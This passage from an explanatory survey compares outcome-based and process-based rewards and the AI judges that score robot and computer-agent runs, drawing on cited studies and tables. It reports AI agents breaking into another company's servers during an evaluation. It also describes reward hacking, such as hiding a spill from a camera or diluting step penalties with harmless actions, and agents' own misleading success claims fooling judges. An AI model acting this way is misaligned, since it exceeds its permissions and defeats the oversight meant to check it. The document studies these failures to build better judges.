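$$R_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_T \text{ satisfies } l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and a process-based reward adds up scores for the steps:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t} r_t(l, \tau_{\le t}).$$

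The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar pair of formulas for language models that solve math problems, where the steps are lines of reasoning and the result is the final answer.

Neither formula determines how much of the recording the judge receives, and published judges cover all four combinations. Most of them assess agents that operate a computer through its screen. The judge in *ANCHOR* (2026) checks the final screen, and the one in *VisCritic* (2026) compares the screens just before and after a single action. The judge in *ZeroGUI* (2025) receives every screenshot. In *Task Success is not Enough* (2024), Guan, Zhou and colleagues showed a model up to 30 frames of a household task and asked it for criticism.

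| | The judge rewards the result | The judge rewards the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge sees one or two images** | *ANCHOR*: does the final screen fit the task description? | *VisCritic*: did this click work, and did it help? |
| **The judge sees the whole recording** | *ZeroGUI*: was the task complete in the last screenshot? | Guan and colleagues: did the robot do anything undesirable? |

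Step scores can also measure either progress towards an outcome or the way the agent gets there. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a collection of labelled runs by computer agents, counts a step as correct if it makes success more likely. Slamming a door makes it more likely to end up shut, so it is a good step by this definition. These labels help show which steps contributed to the result, and the annotators found good steps in failed runs and bad steps in successful ones. But to enforce "shut the door quietly", the scores have to reflect noise as well as progress.

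### Marking the answer or the working

The two kinds of reward became a research topic in mathematics, where a language model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that feedback on final answers alone is enough to get correct answers, and needs fewer labels. Feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, helped to get sound reasoning as well. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a large set of labels for individual steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they showed that supervising the steps can improve reasoning.

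The advantage did not hold consistently for questions about images. In *VILBENCH*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) had seven vision-language models choose the best of several answers. Scoring whole answers beat scoring steps by an average of 0.3 points on four sets of questions, but scoring steps did better by 1.7 points on the fifth. On the two sets where they tried it, averaging the last two step scores beat scoring the whole answer by about half a point. These differences are small and the models are old, so the results are weak evidence for any of the three methods.

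In most of this work, good steps matter because they lead to good answers. But in "unplug the toaster before opening it", the order is part of the request, so a robot that opens the toaster first has disobeyed even if nothing goes wrong.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for process-based reward runs as follows:

1. Some instructions constrain how the agent does something.
2. A reward that depends only on the result is the same whether or not the agent kept to the constraint.
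3. A judge that sees the trajectory can tell whether the agent kept to it.
4. Such instructions therefore need a process-based reward.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since people do say "without spilling" and "quietly". They also leave many constraints unstated. Guan and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands someone scissors points first. Even people who are asked only about success care about the method. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 1,019 runs by computer agents. Annotators had to fail any run in which the agent gave a correct answer that it had not found or checked on the computer. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a more serious case, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers while looking for information to help them in an evaluation.

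The second premise fails when the result shows whether the constraint was followed, as with the clean, dry plate. A designer can also widen what counts as the result. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes how to train a computer agent on filtered recordings, compares an application's database before and after the run and uses a model to judge whether the task called for exactly those changes. This would catch an agent that booked the right table but also cancelled another reservation, though it would miss one that failed to ask the user before booking, unless the database stores the user's consent.

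The conclusion is also a little too strong. Limiting the speed of a robot's arm can prevent slammed doors, and a switch can cut a toaster's power when the cover comes off. These measures prevent the behaviour, so nobody has to detect and penalise it. They don't work for "be polite to the guests", because rudeness has no single movement to block.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because a process-based reward is only as good as the judge that supplies it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) base their training method in *ARMAP* on the assumption that judging a trajectory is usually easier than producing one. This is plausible in their example of finding a particular shoe in an online shop. But judging can be easier than producing and still be too hard to do reliably, and in the shoe example the judge mostly needs to check the result.

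### Same beginning, same end

If two robots start and finish in the same situation but only one kept to the constraint, the judge has to use the middle of the recording to tell them apart. Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, tested this with a shell game. An object sits under one of three cups, the cups swap places, and a model has to decide whether a written list gives the object's true position after every swap. Some wrong lists begin with the wrong cup, which the first frame reveals, while others are wrong only between the first and last positions. A second task used three switches in the same way.

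The models first judged the lists without writing out any reasoning. In the six model-task pairs that passed the researchers' preliminary checks, they scored the true list above one with a wrong beginning 85% to 96% of the time. When only the middle was wrong, they scored the true list higher 46% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Weng and Huang then made pairs of videos with identical first and last frames. They gave each model the same two lists with both videos in a pair. One list was correct for the first video and the other for the second. The table shows how often the models were right about both videos. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

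| Model | Immediate verdict | Verdict after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5% | 70% |
| Molmo2-8B | 2% | 25% |

Scores below 25% are possible because the models usually gave the same answer to both videos. Written reasoning greatly helped three of them, but the videos were unusually easy to follow because every swap had its own still frame with a printed label. When an arrow's position was the only cue, the three better models scored 85%, 48% and 40%.

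Written reasoning brought no significant improvement on 400 ordinary videos, where the models had to find the relevant event themselves. It lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy by 23.5 points when the wrong statement denied that the event had happened. The models can evidently reason about the middle of a video when each frame spells out what happened, but finding the event is a separate difficulty. All the models were open. The best closed models would probably do better, since Feng and colleagues found that they can order two events almost without error.

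The choice of test also affects which judge looks best. Weng and Huang picked the judge that was best at rejecting claims that an event never happened. That judge was 8.9 points less accurate on statements that got a detail of the event wrong than the judge they would have picked by testing on such statements. Someone who needs a judge for "carry the soup without spilling" should therefore test it on recordings of small spills, including spills the robot wipes up before the end.

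### A critic that faulted almost everything

Guan and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could notice bad behaviour that nobody had listed in advance. They collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks, mostly of a person operating a grabber tool that looks like a robot's gripper. From these they built 114 test cases. Each has two videos with the same fault, one video of the task done well, the instruction, and a list of the faults. In all the faulty videos the "robot" reaches its goal, but with a fault such as forcing a cabinet door or dripping pasta sauce on the counter.

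The critic was GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. In a second version of the test, people told it which events in its criticisms had not happened, then let it revise.

| | GPT-4V alone | GPT-4V with human corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Listed faults that it found | 69% | 63% |
| Criticisms that were valid | 62% | 98% |
| Faulty videos that it criticised | 93% | 78% |
| Good videos that it left alone | 6% | 98% |

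GPT-4V found 69% of the faults, but on its own it criticised 94% of the good videos and 93% of the faulty ones, so whether it complained did not show whether a video was faulty. A robot that lost reward for every complaint would have gained almost nothing by behaving well.

The main problem was perception. Of the 262 criticisms of faulty videos, 116 described events that were not in the video. When GPT-4 instead read a person's written account of what happened, it identified the fault in 110 of the 114 cases. This comparison slightly overstates the model's ability, since whoever wrote the account had already picked out the details that mattered. It still suggests that the model had the knowledge needed to judge the tasks, such as that sauce belongs in the bowl.

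GPT-4V did much better at comparisons. Given one good video and one faulty one, it picked the good one 95.6% of the time. But given two good videos or two faulty ones, it reported a difference that didn't exist and labeled one of them flawless. Once a robot is fairly competent, many pairs of attempts will be about equally good, so such a judge would add many false preferences to the training data.

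This test took place in January 2024, and current models are far better at following events. Some of the faults also leave a mess that a final image could show. The study is therefore better evidence of where judges go wrong than of how often they do so today.

### The last screen or the whole record

Computer agents make it easy to compare judgments from final images with judgments from full records, because every action comes with a screenshot and a line of text. For ordinary tasks, the last screen shows most of what a judge needs. *ANCHOR*'s judge checked only the final state, and in 87 of 100 cases it agreed with people who had inspected the trajectories.

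Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, gave the open model Qwen3-VL-8B different parts of the record and asked whether the task had succeeded. These are the results for recordings of people using Ubuntu, a version of Linux:

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last screenshot and a short list of actions | 55.0% |
| First and last screenshots and a detailed list of actions | 58.5% |
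| Every frame at low resolution, with two different prompts | 48.5% and 50.0% |
| Video at higher resolution | 69.0% |
| Video at higher resolution, after training on such recordings | 84.0% |

Seeing every frame helped the model only when the frames were sharp enough to read. At low resolution, it did worse with the full record than with the last screen alone. The rows also differ in their prompts and slightly in their mix of successes and failures, so only the large gaps between them are informative. The failures were successful recordings paired with the wrong instruction, and none showed the right result reached in a forbidden way.

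When Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 judges, showing them the last 16 screenshots instead of just the last one changed accuracy by only two or three points, in no consistent direction. Removing the text record of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. That text includes the agent's own claims, which helps explain why the judges wrongly accepted failed runs about three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones.

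More images can distract a judge from the one that matters. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) always included the decisive screenshot and added others from the same run. The verdicts got worse as they added more screenshots, but the same amount of random noise did no harm. In their system, one component searches a written timeline of the run and another answers questions about one screenshot at a time.

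These studies mostly ask whether the agent succeeded. Judges do worse at grading how the agent carried out the task. For successful runs, Sun, Cheng and colleagues also had judges choose between two grades for how well the agent's actions fitted the instruction. The best judge scored 58.7%, on a measure where giving every run the same grade scores 50%.

Wang and colleagues tested step-by-step judgement more thoroughly. They divided 305 long computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals and collected 67,264 human labels for the agents' steps. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a second human annotator on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

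| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Has it completed the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did this step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal possible at all? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

Completing a subgoal is a smaller outcome, and the model judges it nearly as well as a person does. The model is much worse than a person at judging progress, which a reward for each step usually requires, perhaps partly because progress is a matter of opinion. If an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, reasonable judges could disagree about whether it made progress.

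### Unforeseen methods, exploited steps and false alarms

A judge that rewards the process may penalize a good but unexpected method. If the kitchen robot has to open a jar, a judge that checks for a twist of the lid may mark the robot down for holding the jar under hot water first. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this problem in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. When a language model wrote the marking scheme, it frequently added requirements that the task didn't mention, and agents that had done the job lost points.

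One remedy is to write constraints as bans. "Don't break the jar" leaves every other method open, while "grip the lid and turn it anticlockwise" allows only one. Rosset and colleagues also judge the result separately, so success by an unexpected route still counts. But people agree less about process than about outcome, so a judge of process has a less definite standard to meet. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among their annotators was 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the agent had succeeded and 0.36 to 0.45 on whether it had worked well.

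A second objection is that step scores give the agent something to exploit at every step. As *VeriGate* (2026) puts the trade-off, a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to cheat but gives little guidance, while a learned judge of steps gives plenty of guidance and can be biased or fooled. Averaging doesn't remove the problem. Wan and colleagues reward a run $i$ of $N_i$ steps with

$$R_i = S_i^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N_i} \sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}},$$

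where $S_i^{\text{traj}}$ scores the whole run and $S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$ scores step $k$. If a harmful step scores 0 and a harmless one scores 1, a single harmful step costs 0.2 in a run of ten steps but only 0.02 in a run of 100. An agent could bury its misdeeds under harmless clicks. The score for the whole run takes redundant steps into account, which should discourage this.

Wan and colleagues trained agents with the combined reward, and these agents succeeded on 29.8% of new tasks, compared with 26.5% for agents trained on programmed checks of the result. The improvement may have come from the score for the whole run, so it doesn't show that the step scores helped. On a separate set of hard cases, fewer than half of the steps their judge flagged as errors were actually errors. Evidently, training can still work with rough step scores when the reward uses only their average.

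*MONA* (2025) addresses a kind of exploitation that takes several steps to set up. Suppose the kitchen robot slides a cereal box between the camera and the stove, and nine steps later spills soup behind it. Ordinary training values an action by the discounted sum of the rewards that follow, so moving the box gets credit for the penalty that the robot later avoids. MONA trains the agent on each step by itself, using

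$$r_t^{I} + r_t^{A},$$

where $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer looks ahead, but later rewards never flow back to the action. Moving the box now earns only what the overseer thinks of moving a box, so the robot has no reason to learn the trick unless the overseer approves of it.

The method doesn't prevent a single step from fooling the overseer, a problem that *MONA* treats as easier to deal with. It also brings back the objection about unforeseen methods. If holding the jar under hot water looks pointless to the overseer, the robot gets no credit for it when the lid comes off.

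The third objection is that false alarms add up over a run, as they do for "never spill". If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of steps, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a faultless run of 50 steps is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64 .$$

How much false alarms matter depends on how they affect the reward. If an alarm removes only that step's one-fiftieth of the reward, a faultless robot loses 2% on average. A careless robot loses about as much to false alarms, so the two can still be compared. If one alarm cancels the whole reward, as a ban seems to require, nearly two thirds of faultless runs receive no reward. Keeping that share below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per step.

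Real mistakes tend to cluster, which lowers this figure but also makes checking every alarm twice less effective. If mistakes were independent, a second check would cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.04% per step, and only 2% of faultless runs would fail. But Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that strong judges tend to be wrong about the same runs, and a majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone.

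A marking scheme can also penalise one real mistake by the agent several times. If the robot fills the wrong bowl, carries it to the table and sets it down, a strict scheme might fail all three steps because they involve the wrong bowl. Rosset and colleagues write criteria that can each be scored independently, so the robot here would lose points only for its choice of bowl.

### Test the result, watch for the constraint

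Much of the trouble comes from judging every step for general quality. A designer can instead test the result and watch only for what the instruction rules out. With $S = 1$ if the result passes its test, and $C_j = 1$ if the robot kept to constraint $j$, the reward is

$$R = S \times C_1 \times C_2 \times \dots \times C_k .$$

When an instruction has no constraints, the reward is just $R = S$, so the robot loses no reward for using an unexpected method. The formula gives no reward for partial success, but a designer who wants to guide early training can replace $S$ with a graded score.

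Many constraints also apply at one identifiable moment, which makes them much cheaper to check.

| Constraint | When to check | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug the toaster before opening it | as the cover comes off | one frame that shows the plug |
| Hand over the scissors handle first | at the handover | one frame |
| Ask the user before paying | just before payment | the log of messages |
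| Shut the door without slamming it | as the door closes | a microphone |
| Carry the soup without spilling | the whole trip | video of the bowl and the floor |

Only the soup needs continuous watching. The toaster rule is about order, but a judge can check it from a single frame taken when the cover comes off, provided the toaster then stays unplugged. With that single check, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would wrongly fail 2% of careful robots instead of 64%. Something still has to recognise when the cover comes off, as a reward machine's labelling function does.

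*Fara-1.5* describes a similar scheme for choosing training examples. For tasks that change data in a simulated application, the database comparison tests the result. A separate model rates each run's efficiency from 1 to 5, and the scheme rejects runs rated below 4. A third check rejects any run in which the agent should have consulted the user but continued without approval. On live websites, where there is no database to inspect, the scheme uses Rosset and colleagues' step-by-step score instead.

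Judging the outcome can require more than a recording. A document may look finished on the screen even though the agent never saved it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that can open files and query databases after the agent has stopped, and that abstains when the evidence is inconclusive. On OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, this judge accepted 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary judge. Some of that improvement comes from caution, since the new judge reached a verdict on only 78% of runs and confirmed slightly fewer of the real successes (71.3%, against 75.0%).

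Unstated constraints remain difficult, because people who ask for scissors don't explain how to hold them. Rosset and colleagues check the record separately for side effects the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. For robots, Guan and colleagues propose that a general model suggest what might have gone wrong and that specialised detectors confirm it, using sources such as depth cameras, sound or the gripper's own sensors. Even when people stood in for perfect detectors, their critic missed more than a third of the listed faults.
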